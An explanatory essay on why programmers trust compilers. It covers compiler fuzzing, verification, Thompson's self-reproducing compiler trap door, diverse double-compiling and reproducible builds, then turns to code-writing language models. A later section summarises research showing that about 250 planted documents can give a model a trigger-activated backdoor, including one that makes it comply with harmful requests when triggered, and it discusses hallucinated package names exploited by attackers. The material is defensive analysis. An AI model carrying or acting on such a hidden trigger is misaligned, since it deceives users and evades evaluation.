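The first FORTRAN compiler had plenty of errors when it reached users. Ryckman remembered "many translation errors" at General Motors, though he called FORTRAN a major success there. At IBM, Hal Stern sorted customers' telegrams reporting problems and passed each one to whoever had written the relevant section of the compiler. That person found the fault and produced correction cards. According to Backus, Stern then sent the cards to every installation. Each installation combined them with a master tape to make a corrected copy of the compiler.

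A compiler error could affect every user, but IBM had to fix it only once. If a programmer in Detroit corrected a wrong address in a hand-coded loop, the fix didn't help a programmer in Los Angeles who had made the same mistake.

Errors in a compiler were also found sooner when many installations shared it. Suppose an error affects one program in 1,000, and 60 installations each compile ten programs a day. A single installation would take 100 days on average to encounter the error, but one of the 60 would encounter it within about two days. An error that affects one program in a million would stay hidden from all 60 for four or five years, so the errors that remain after heavy use are the rare ones. Even common errors are removed only if users realise that the compiler is at fault, which is hard when a program runs normally and prints a slightly wrong number.

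### Random programs

Government validation suites could not give an error rate. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah instead used fuzzing, which tests a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. People had tried random tests on COBOL compilers as early as 1962. The Utah group's tool, Csmith, generated C programs that were much more complicated than those early tests.

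Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print. Each program Csmith generates therefore ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the program's variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers and compare the checksums. If two compilers agree and a third differs, the third is probably wrong. This test would miss an error common to all the compilers, but the testers never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

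A disagreement isn't evidence of a bug if the C standard allows it. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. The programs Csmith generates must not depend on any of them. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, choosing at random from the constructs that C's grammar allows at each point, and discards any piece that fails its safety checks. For example, if it is generating `p + func()` and the function might change `p`, it discards the call and tries something else. If it can't tell beforehand whether a sum will overflow, it adds a check that runs with the program.

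One of the errors it found needs only three lines to reproduce:

```
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
return x > y;
```

The version of GCC in a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255. The result should have been 0, for false, but the compiled code returned 1. The eight bits that represent 255 in an unsigned char represent −1 in a signed one, and the compiler seems to have read them as signed. Ubuntu had modified its copy of GCC heavily, and the original didn't have the error.

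The random programs were much longer. Programs averaging 81 kilobytes exposed the most distinct crashes, but no compiler developer will investigate a report of that size. The group had to cut each failing program down to a few lines without introducing undefined behaviour. Even so, the group estimated that each error cost less than $1,000 to find.

Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, five of them commercial. Every one crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours. In three years the group reported more than 325 errors, including 281 in GCC and LLVM, the open-source framework behind the clang compiler. Of those 281, 95 produced wrong code. Programmers who suspect a compiler often turn off its optimiser, but 11 of the wrong-code errors occurred without optimisation. GCC's developers considered 25 of the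 79 errors in their compiler serious enough to delay a release.

GCC's own tests ran 75.1% of the compiler's lines but had missed these errors. Adding 10,000 random programs generated by Csmith raised that figure only to 75.6%. Csmith presumably found the errors by running the same lines in new combinations. The designers of the COBOL and FORTRAN test suites had known they could not cover such combinations.

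The group compiled a million random programs with successive versions of GCC and LLVM, at five optimisation settings. GCC produced wrong code in 0.042% of tests with version 3.0 and 0.005% with version 4.5, or about one test in 18,500. LLVM's rate fell from 0.2% to 0.0002%, or two tests in a million, though one version in between reached 7.5%.

These miscompilation rates apply only to Csmith's programs. The group had tuned Csmith to stress optimisers, so compilers might miscompile ordinary code less often. But the programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so they could not reveal errors in how compilers handle those features. LLVM's developers had also been fixing the errors that Csmith found, which made its programs an easier test for each new version. A single error can cause a compiler to miscompile thousands of random programs, so the rates do not show how many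 errors it contains.

### Deleting code that never runs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) presented a way to test a compiler without comparing it to a second one. The method runs a working program on a chosen input, records which statements run, and randomly deletes some of those that don't. On the same input, the shortened program must give the same result as the original. If it doesn't, the compiler has made a mistake.

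This works because a compiler has to translate a program for every possible input. It can't know that certain statements will never run on this one, and removing them may change which optimisations it applies. One of GCC's own tests passes three small records to a function that checks ten values, with lines such as

`if (x.c != 10) abort();`

All the values are correct, so the program should never call `abort`. Deleting five of the ten calls made the function short enough for clang to copy it into the code that called it. One optimisation then fetched a three-byte record as a four-byte unit. Another treated this as an undefined read past the end of the record and left out the instructions that filled the record in. The two optimisations were already incompatible, but the original test had never made them interact. The developer who fixed the problem called it "very, very concerning".

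In 11 months, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed errors in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which produced wrong code. Csmith had found the same number of wrong-code errors in these compilers by 2011, but the new method took less than a third of the time, and developers had already fixed many of the errors Csmith found. The comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, since most of its starting programs came from Csmith. A project page at UC Davis later listed 1,602 errors found by this method and its successors, 1,007 of them fixed.

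Researchers are still improving these methods, mainly to test optimisers. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) cites studies of GCC and LLVM in which optimisation was more prone to error than other parts of the compiler. Fuzz4All, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues presented in 2024, used language models to generate test programs in six languages and found 98 errors in compilers and similar systems, including GCC and clang. Programs generated this way can use features that Csmith leaves out, but they may contain undefined behaviour, so when two compilers give different results, the fault may be in the program. Crashes are easier to judge, because no program should crash a compiler.

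### Why a compiler with many errors can deserve trust

Compiler developers sometimes doubt that errors found by fuzzers, which test compilers with random programs, are worth fixing. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such errors affect real software. The study used 45 miscompilation errors that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers had found 27, users had reported 10, and the other eight came from Alive, a tool for proving small LLVM optimisations correct. The software was 309 packages from Debian, a version of Linux, totalling more than 10 million lines of code.

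For each error, the researchers built three compilers: one from just before the repair, one from just after, and one that printed a warning whenever it reached the repaired code and whenever the error could have occurred. They compiled every package with all three. If the first two compilers produced different object code, they ran the package's own tests on both versions.

| | Found by fuzzers | Reported by users | Found by Alive |
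|---|---|---|---|
| Errors studied | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Successful package builds | 8,284 | 3,070 | 2,472 |
| Reached the faulty part of the compiler | 70% | 65% | 43% |
| May have triggered the error | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Object code differed | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Builds with a new test failure | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The object code differed in 705 of the 13,826 builds, but only two of these failed a test that the repaired compiler's version passed. One was zsh, a program for typing commands. It temporarily replaces a colon in some text with an end marker, reads as far as the marker and then puts the colon back. The faulty compiler moved the last step ahead of the reading, so zsh read too far and reported an error. The other was LevelDB, a database program, which tried to write to a directory because the compiled code had lost the name of the file.

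A lack of test failures doesn't prove that the other programs were unharmed. In the 39 packages where Marcozzi and colleagues could measure test coverage, the tests ran a median of 47% of the statements, and about 13% of the test runs for the fuzzer-found errors did not work at all. They therefore repeated the experiment with SQLite, a database whose tests run more than 98% of its statements. One of the fuzzer-found errors caused a failure in the test code, not the database. The compiled code gave the remainder of 232 divided by 78 as 254 instead of 76. The researchers also inspected a sample of the altered instructions by hand. Many made no difference to what the program did, and others would have mattered only in very unusual circumstances.

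The user-reported errors make the result more convincing. Each had already broken a real program, yet they did no more damage to the 309 packages than the errors found with random programs. The researchers suggest that in a mature compiler, developers have already fixed the errors that common code would trigger. Real code rarely triggers the errors that remain, so one that has broken a real program is hardly more likely than the others to break another. One would expect this after years of telegrams and correction cards, or their modern equivalents.

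So a compiler can contain many errors and still deserve everyday trust, because a user cares about the chance that one of them will affect a particular program. For example, if a compiler had 1,000 errors and each spoiled one program in ten million, it would miscompile at most one program in 10,000. Programmers make mistakes far more often than that, so someone whose program fails should usually suspect the program first. The real chance is unknown. Marcozzi and colleagues studied errors one at a time, whereas a working compiler contains many at once. LLVM had more than 10,000 open bug reports in August 2019, though by no means all of them were miscompilations.

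This argument is much weaker for unusual code. Yang and colleagues warn that people who write operating system kernels, use obscure compiler options or generate code automatically can run into compiler bugs quite often. They point to GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, whose developers blamed compiler bugs for most problems in building it. Newer compilers have also had fewer users to find their bugs. An attacker can also exploit a bug that is harmless in ordinary programs by writing source code to trigger it.

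Miscompilations happen even in ordinary programs. By a cautious count, application developers independently reported eight of the wrong-code errors that Csmith had already found. People compiling the video player mplayer ran into an error that Le and colleagues had already reported. One miscompilation in 10,000 programs may be acceptable for a video player, but not for software that controls an aircraft.

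### Proving the compiler correct

The most thorough response to wrong code is to prove that a compiler never produces it. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, led the development of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, meaning that a small program verifies every step.

The proof needs an exact definition of a correct translation. Let P(x) be the set of results that the C standard allows a source program to produce from input x, and let T(x) be the set of results that the object code can produce. The translation is correct for that input if

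T(x) ⊆ P(x)

Object code may do only what the source program allows, a relation called refinement. If a C program calls two functions inside one expression and the standard lets either go first, the program might print "ab" or "ba". Object code that always prints "ab" is correct, but object code that can print "aa" is not. The object code doesn't have to be capable of every behavior the source program allows, because compilers are free to settle choices that the standard leaves open.

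CompCert's proof covers every input to every program the compiler successfully compiles, so nobody has to check the compiled code case by case. The proof does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array. It also relies on formal descriptions of C and the processor, and in 2011 it did not cover the whole compiler.

Csmith found errors in both of these places. Version 1.6 of CompCert for PowerPC processors miscompiled the expression

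`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should give 1. The compiled code gave 0. This error and five like it were in the front end, the part that first reads the source code, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more errors came from the description of the PowerPC. CompCert put −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768, because the description omitted that limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

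CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and could find no wrong-code errors in its latest development version. They found wrong-code errors in every other compiler they tested, and all of those compilers had errors in their middle stages. Le and colleagues later found some faults in CompCert's front end but none in the proved parts. The results of these two separate attempts to break the compiler agree with the proof. This is better evidence than the proof alone, because a proof can't show that its own description of C is wrong.

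CompCert supports only part of C, does not support C++ and performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM. Every new optimisation needs a proof, and few compiler developers have the skills to write one. The assembler and libraries still need separate checks. So does the program itself, because any mistakes in its source code carry over into the compiled code.

### Checking each translation

In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each translation a compiler produces instead of proving the compiler itself correct. This suits a compiler such as LLVM, which has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and changes constantly. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues judged that automatically verifying the source code of optimisations that deal with memory was out of reach. Checking what an optimisation did to one program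 is much easier.

One of the LLVM errors that Csmith found shows how such a check works. If x is an integer and c1 is less than c2, a compiler can shorten "x equals c1 or x is less than c2" to "x is less than c2". LLVM applied this rule to

`(x == 0) || (x < -3)`

and produced `x < -3`. It should not have, because 0 is not less than −3. LLVM had compared the two as unsigned numbers, where the bits of −3 stand for 4,294,967,293. To check the translation, a validator doesn't need to know why LLVM made the change. It looks for a value of x that makes one expression true and the other false, and 0 is such a value. If no such value exists, the change is correct for every x. A test would reveal the error only if somebody happened to run the program with x equal to 0.

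Alive2 checks optimisations in LLVM. It compares a function before and after optimisation and either proves that the second version refines the first or produces inputs for which it doesn't (Lopes and Regehr, *Alive2 Part 1*). It does this by turning both versions into logical formulas and giving them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. In *Alive2* (2021), Lopes, Lee and colleagues ran the tool on LLVM's own test suite and found 47 new errors, 28 of which developers had fixed by the time of the paper.

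Some of these errors, like the old disputes over FORTRAN and COBOL, arose because a language was vaguely defined. LLVM translates source code into an intermediate language before optimising it, and an informal English document defines that language. The document was vague about how an instruction that chooses between two values should treat an undefined one. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible answers, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which caused miscompilations in real use. No checker could determine which part was wrong, so the researchers had to persuade LLVM's developers to agree on an answer. The researchers also contributed eight corrections to the document.

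Alive2 can miss compiler errors for several reasons. It follows a loop for only a limited number of passes, so it can miss an error that first appears on a later one. It checks one function at a time, and its limits on time and memory leave some functions unchecked. Its designers accepted some missed errors in order to avoid false alarms. It also checks only the compiler's work within the intermediate language, not the translation from C into that language or the final translation into machine instructions.

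*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to that final step for 64-bit ARM processors. LLVM generates the code for the operating systems on about three billion Android and two billion Apple devices. The paper's tool, arm-tv, translates the ARM instructions back into LLVM's intermediate language and uses a modified Alive2 to compare the result with the original. It found 45 previously unknown miscompilations, most of which LLVM's developers have since fixed. That is a lot for one part of a widely used compiler, though the total doesn't show how many real programs they affected.

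One of the 45 errors involved an operation that replaces a single byte in a row of 16. If a program specified position 20, which doesn't exist, LLVM's definition allowed the operation to produce a useless result, but the compiled code overwrote memory beyond the row, which an attacker might have been able to exploit. Code from the repaired compiler keeps only the last four bits of the position, which always give a number from 0 to 15. Comparing two compilers would have exposed the error only if a test used a bad position and the damage showed up in the output. But arm-tv's results depend on its own model of the processor. The researchers wrote the rules for about 1,400 instructions by hand and derived a second set from ARM's official machine-readable description.

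The project grew out of a conversation with a software architect at a large car manufacturer who wanted to use the latest version of LLVM. Safety-critical projects usually keep one compiler version for the whole life of a product. Berger and colleagues explain that the aim is to have a compiler whose faults and workarounds are well known. This avoids new compiler errors, but the manufacturer also misses later fixes. If its engineers could validate each translation, they could use a new release without assuming it was free of errors.

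## Tampering with compilers and with code-writing models

Tests that find accidental compiler errors are poor protection against deliberate tampering. A compiler altered to mistranslate only the program that checks passwords would pass every government validation suite, and testing it with a million programs from Csmith would almost certainly not expose the change.

### An alteration missing from the source

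Between March 1972 and June 1973, two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, looked for weaknesses in Multics. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), discusses trap doors, which are hidden ways into a system. An intruder could put one in a program's object code, where nobody reading the source would see it, but the next recompilation would remove it. Karger and Schell therefore considered a trap door in the compiler, which would reinsert the others when it recompiled those programs. The Multics PL/I compiler was written in PL/I, so an altered compiler could also pass on the alteration whenever someone used it to compile a new version of the compiler.

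Ken Thompson made the idea famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He wrote that he had read of it in an Air Force critique of Multics. He couldn't find the reference, so he listed it as "Unknown Air Force Document".

He started with a harmless example. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler is itself a C program, and its source defines `\n` simply as `'\n'`. The character's number is only in the object code of whichever compiler compiles that source. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character 11. The existing compiler would reject `'\v'`, so the programmer first writes

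`if(c == 'v') return(11);`

and compiles the compiler. The new version accepts `\v`, so the programmer can change the line to

`if(c == 'v') return('\v');`

From then on, each compiler passes the number 11 to the next, although the source no longer contains it.

A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson described a compiler with two additions. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. The other recognised the compiler's own source and put both additions into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker could delete the additions from the source, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that checking source code could not protect people from untrusted code, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the code might matter more.

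Thompson seems to have tried this attack at Bell Laboratories, but two accounts, neither of them firsthand, disagree about how it ended. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson deceived another group there, which never detected the change. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself and rebuilt it from assembly language, which happened to remove the alteration.

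Wheeler also records a real attack. In 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc infected installations of Delphi, a compiler for Windows programs. Every program that an infected installation compiled carried the virus, so developers passed it to their customers even though their own source code was clean. Unlike Thompson's alteration, Induc did not depend on a compiler compiling itself, but reading a program's source code would not have revealed it either.

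### Compiling the compiler twice

Recompiling a suspect compiler with itself doesn't help, because a tampered compiler would put the alteration back. Wheeler's method, which he called diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler. It develops a short suggestion that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Let S be the compiler's source code and A the suspect object code, which its supplier produced by having the compiler compile itself. Let T be an independent compiler, and write c(S, X) for the object code that compiler X produces from S. The check has three steps:

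1. Compile S with T, which gives B₁ = c(S, T).
2. Compile S again with the result, which gives B₂ = c(S, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ will not match A, because different compilers choose different instructions. But if A, like B₁, is a faithful translation of S, the two should behave alike. Wheeler compares them to two compiled versions of a program that prints 2 + 2, which contain different instructions but both print 4. A compiler's output is object code, so c(S, A) and c(S, B₁) should be identical. A faithful A also reproduces itself when it compiles S, so B₂ should equal A. If A contains a self-copying alteration that isn't in S, B₂ will lack it and won't match A, unless T adds the same alteration.

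The method therefore assumes that T contains nothing that would corrupt this particular compilation. T needs to compile only one program, so a compiler with a machine-checked proof would be a good choice even if it, or the code it produces, were too slow for everyday use. T must also compile S as its programmers intended, which it may not do if they used nonstandard features. The compiler being tested must always produce the same output from the same input, and the computer and the comparison program must be trustworthy. Somebody must still review S, because a match shows only that the object code corresponds to the source, which could itself be malicious.

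Wheeler tested the method on a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The comparison failed, and the differences showed that the compiler was looking for a login program. He then checked GCC with a compiler from Intel, which had little reason to copy GCC's code. Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile three newer versions of GCC, so he used version 3.0.4. At first the results didn't match. After a long search, he found that GCC's build procedure reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler was a mixture of two compilers' output. Once he corrected this, the files were identical.

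This showed that the method works on a large compiler, but Wheeler had built the copy of GCC himself. An attempt to check the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, failed because the distributor had not recorded exactly how it built the compiler. So the experiment did not establish whether the compiler that Fedora's users were running had been tampered with.

### Reproducible builds

Many projects have since fixed the problem Wheeler had with Fedora. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets identical object code. Dates and directory names that end up in the output often prevent this. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that has promoted the practice, explains in its June report that if a build is reproducible, independent parties can rebuild the program and agree on whether somebody tampered with the supplier's copy.

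Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (May 2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. A live page from Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 of that release's packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. The project's June report gives a rate of up to 93% in 2024 for Nix, another large software collection, and two-thirds for the Android apps in the IzzyOnDroid collection. It also describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only after independent rebuilders have confirmed it.

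Elsewhere the practice has barely started. A study summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026) in its February report looked at 2,000 projects that use Docker, a system for bundling a program with everything it needs to run. Only 56% produced a working bundle, and 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes. Changing the build settings raised that share to about 21%. Cannon (2026), a longtime Python developer, writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's public package index has no defined way to do reproducible builds. Cannon cites SolarWinds as a reason to care, because intruders used that company's build system to add malicious code to its updates.

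Reproducible builds would expose tampering like that, but not necessarily Thompson's kind. If everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program and find nothing wrong, so someone still has to check the compiler by an independent route.

### Why programmers trusted compilers anyway

Programmers had relied on compilers for decades before Wheeler published his method, and few have ever used it. Many had presumably never thought about tampering, and those who had could give some fair reasons not to worry. Compilers came from a few suppliers, often the company that made the computer or its operating system. Anyone who suspected IBM's compiler had just as much reason to suspect IBM's operating system, so relying on the compiler added little risk. A supplier caught tampering would also have lost customers.

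Thousands of people also ran copies of the same compiler, and some studied its output while looking for bugs. Wheeler notes that every additional compiler an attacker alters increases the risk of discovery. Later changes to a compiler can also break a hidden alteration or make it misbehave visibly, as in the story of the extra byte.

These reasons made tampering risky but didn't rule it out. Borland, a well-known maker of compilers, released versions of its InterBase database from 1994 to 2001 with a hidden account that gave full control. Its customers apparently didn't find the account, but outside programmers did, less than six months after Borland published the source code in July 2000. InterBase's original developer thought it was a clumsy internal shortcut and not malicious. Either way, Borland's good reputation and years of use had not exposed it. A supplier's reputation is also little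 protection against an intruder the supplier hasn't noticed.

### Poisoned training data

Much of a language model's training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means planting documents in that data to change what the model does, often only when a particular trigger phrase appears.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that about 250 planted documents could teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whatever the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at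 every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests when the trigger was present and mostly behaved normally otherwise. An ordinary evaluation can miss this, just as a validation suite would miss Thompson's alteration.

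But gibberish is of little use to an intruder, and these experiments didn't involve writing code. The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through a great deal of further training. In one experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. The results are good evidence that the quantity of clean data alone doesn't protect a model, but they don't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial coding model.

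Wheeler's method would not settle whether a code-writing model has been tampered with, because most of the method's assumptions do not hold for a trained model. The closest equivalent of a compiler's source code is the training data and the training program, and the equivalent of recompiling is retraining the model.

| What the method needs | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Public for GCC and many others | Developers seldom publish all their training data |
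| An independent tool that gives the source the same meaning | Another compiler for the same language | No standard defines which model the data should produce |
| The same output every time | Usual, sometimes after repairs | Training involves random choices and variable rounding |
| Source that people can review | Long, but written to be read | Far too much text for anyone to read |

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training spreads such sums over many processors, so the order can vary, and tiny differences can grow over millions of steps. Engineers can fix the order and the random choices, though this usually slows training. Retraining could then reveal that someone had swapped or altered the finished model, but it would be enormously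 expensive for a leading model.

Even a perfect match would not reveal poisoned data, because the planted documents are part of the source and an untampered rebuild would reproduce their effect. Wheeler's method relies on people reviewing the source to catch such problems, and here they would have to find 250 documents among many millions.

The informal reasons for trusting compilers apply only partly to code-writing models. Leading models also come from a few companies with reputations to protect, but an honest company can still train its model on a web page that a stranger has poisoned. Millions of people use these models, but they make different requests and get different code, so they are less likely to notice the same fault than people who all run one compiler.

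### Invented package names

An attacker can also exploit a model's ordinary mistakes without tampering with the model. Programs often rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker has registered one of these invented names and published malicious code under it, anyone who follows the recommendation installs that code.

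In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked every package name in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Churilov reused the questions from an earlier study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024, which had found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model among the newer five did about as well as the others. These five are no longer the strongest models, and some ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the best current systems may invent package names less often.

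Rates also depend on the model and the question. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the smaller models in three open families invented 38% to 48% of the packages they recommended, and the larger ones 18% to 28%. Users can also mislead a model by naming a package that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes one such request that misled 16 of 17 models. In another case, a model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which would give a reader less reason to check it. These two cases are single examples and don't show how often such errors occur.

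Most invented package names do no harm because the installation fails. An attacker needs names that models invent repeatedly. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used requests from real users, found 21 invented names among 325 JavaScript packages recommended by newer models, and each appeared only once. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. About 1% of the invented names were registered as real packages within six months. If the most frequently invented names were no more likely to be registered than the rest, about one in 2,500 package mentions would be an invented name that somebody later registered, not necessarily with bad intentions.

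There is some evidence of actual malice. Registries had already removed malware published under at least 23 of the names in Churilov's study, and malware appeared under one name after the tests. Loupia (2026) reported in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours under plausible names of the kind models invent. The attackers may not have got these names from a model, since plausible names also fool people.

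### Checking what the model produces

Checking that a package exists before installing it catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to make this check while the model is still generating the name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of inventions and found all four on PyPI. One, which a model might suggest for extracting tables from PDF files, was an unrelated text formatter last updated in 2012. It is safer for an organisation to keep a list of reviewed packages and let programmers and coding agents install only those. This works no matter who suggested the package or why.

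In one respect, a flaw that a poisoned model puts into a program is easier to find than Thompson's, because it has to appear in the source code the model writes, which people can read and check with analysis tools. (A coding agent could also do damage by running a command, so its operators need to limit what it can reach.) But malicious source code can look like an ordinary mistake. Wheeler recounts how in 2003 someone tried to slip two lines into the Linux kernel that used `=`, which changes a value in C, where a reader would expect `==`, which only compares two values. The developers examined the lines and recognised an attack only after the project's tools flagged an unexplained difference between files.

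A team could also have a second model, from a different company, review the code, much as Wheeler used a second compiler. This could catch a flaw planted in only one model. Wheeler could be fairly confident that Intel's compiler and GCC didn't share a hidden alteration, because separate organisations had written them. But two language models from different companies may have trained on many of the same web pages, including the poisoned ones.

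## The argument that AI is the next compiler, premise by premise

Most safeguards against a tampered model depend on somebody examining the source code it writes. Many programmers expect people to stop doing that, and they cite compilers as the precedent. *Read the code* (2026), whose author still reads everything AI contributes, quotes the app developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who predicts that manual review of AI-written code will die out because programmers don't generally audit what their compilers generate. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that a similar argument came up repeatedly at a conference of AI developers in New York. Its proponents said that an old guard resisted C forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly language, and that the same thing is happening now.

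Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, gives a longer version. Programmers of the 1950s feared that compiled code would be inefficient, that they would lose control of the machine and that their skills would lose status. Haldar thinks today's debate has "exactly the same shape". Parts of this history are too rosy. Haldar writes that by 1958 the FORTRAN compiler was generating over half of all code run on IBM computers, but the survey covered 26 installations and counted problems, not code. Haldar also has compilers handling low-level details "flawlessly", which would have surprised the customers who sent IBM telegrams in 1957. The argument can do without these claims:

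1. Expert programmers once rejected compiled code for the reasons people now give against relying on AI-written code.
2. The experts were wrong, and programmers stopped reading compiled code.
3. A language model does for a request in English what a compiler does for source code.

So programmers will stop reading AI-written code, and they should.

Some teams already use AI-written code without human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications and scenarios, and coding agents write and run the code until it satisfies them. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, or about $250,000 in a working year.

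### Speed then, correctness now

Programmers in 1954 mainly doubted that compiled code would be fast, while critics of AI-written code mainly doubt that it is correct. Programmers could check a given program's speed by timing it, and a slow program still gives the right answer. Errors are harder to catch because an incorrect program can appear to work for months.

The two doubts, about speed and about correctness, also allow different compromises. In a 1965 briefing cited by Haldar, Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still write more efficient code than a COBOL compiler, but questioned how many such programmers an average installation had, or needed. That was a sensible answer about speed, because a manager could weigh a known slowdown against the salaries saved. A business can accept some wrong results too, but it needs to know roughly how often they occur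 and what they cost.

Some of the old objections resemble today's. Mersel complained in 1960 that compilers made debugging harder, and people debugging code they didn't write make a similar complaint today. Worries about jobs and prestige have hardly changed, but they aren't evidence of whether the code works.

The sceptics had good grounds for the efficiency objection, and they mostly dropped it after FORTRAN produced sufficiently efficient code. This precedent shows that engineers can overcome a reasonable objection, but it gives no reason to dismiss one before they have done so.

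### Automations that fell short

People remember the compiler because it succeeded. Other inventions came with similar promises, and some of their promoters also expected programmers to resist.

Martin (1982), in *Application Development Without Programmers*, wrote that "a new wave is crashing in" after 20 years of little change. He meant what were later called fourth-generation languages, in which a user describes a result, such as a list of overdue accounts by region, and the software determines the steps. He expected many professionals to "instinctively resist" some of the new methods. Programmers resist both good and bad tools, so their resistance is poor evidence of whether a new tool is good.

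New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles tried one of these languages, IDEAL, for a new computer system. The New Jersey Assembly's *Public Hearing* (1985) records what happened, mostly in the words of Price Waterhouse, which built the system. In late 1984, when about half of the system was programmed, an engineer from IDEAL's supplier said response times might suffer if the state connected many terminals. Price Waterhouse ran tests with 40 terminals, then 70, 110 and about 150. At least one test handled nearly the full volume of transactions expected in real use, but IDEAL proved far more sensitive to the number of terminals than to the number of transactions. By October 1985 the state had paid almost $5.5 million, and about 20 people were rewriting the overnight programs in COBOL. A sceptic with the old objection of 1954 would have been right in this case. Price Waterhouse had an obvious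 interest in blaming the language, but its staff would hardly have recoded so much if IDEAL had been fast enough.

CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools promised to automate more of the work. In the 1980s Higher Order Software advertised USE.IT, with which developers drew up specifications on a graphics terminal. The software checked the specifications for logical errors, then automatically generated the source code and documentation. Organisations bought many CASE tools but often didn't use them. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study in which, one year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used. *Current utilization of CASE technology* (McMurtrey, Teng and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the tools had not lived up to their billing as a "silver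 bullet".

One year may have been too soon to judge the tools. Kemerer quotes a trade publication's forecast that productivity would fall by half for six months, return to normal for six, and then rise by 30 to 50%. An organisation would lose three months' worth of work in the first half-year and would not make it up until 18 to 22 months after adoption. The forecast was not based on quantitative studies, but it suggests that some buyers gave up on tools that might eventually have made them more productive.

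Some of these inventions succeeded. People still use specialised languages to query databases, and spreadsheets let millions of people do calculations that once needed a programmer. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that "experts doubted compilers and were wrong" is one result among several. The CASE figures are also a poor guide to whether people will adopt language models, because programmers already use them heavily. That heavy use doesn't settle whether programmers can safely leave the output unread.

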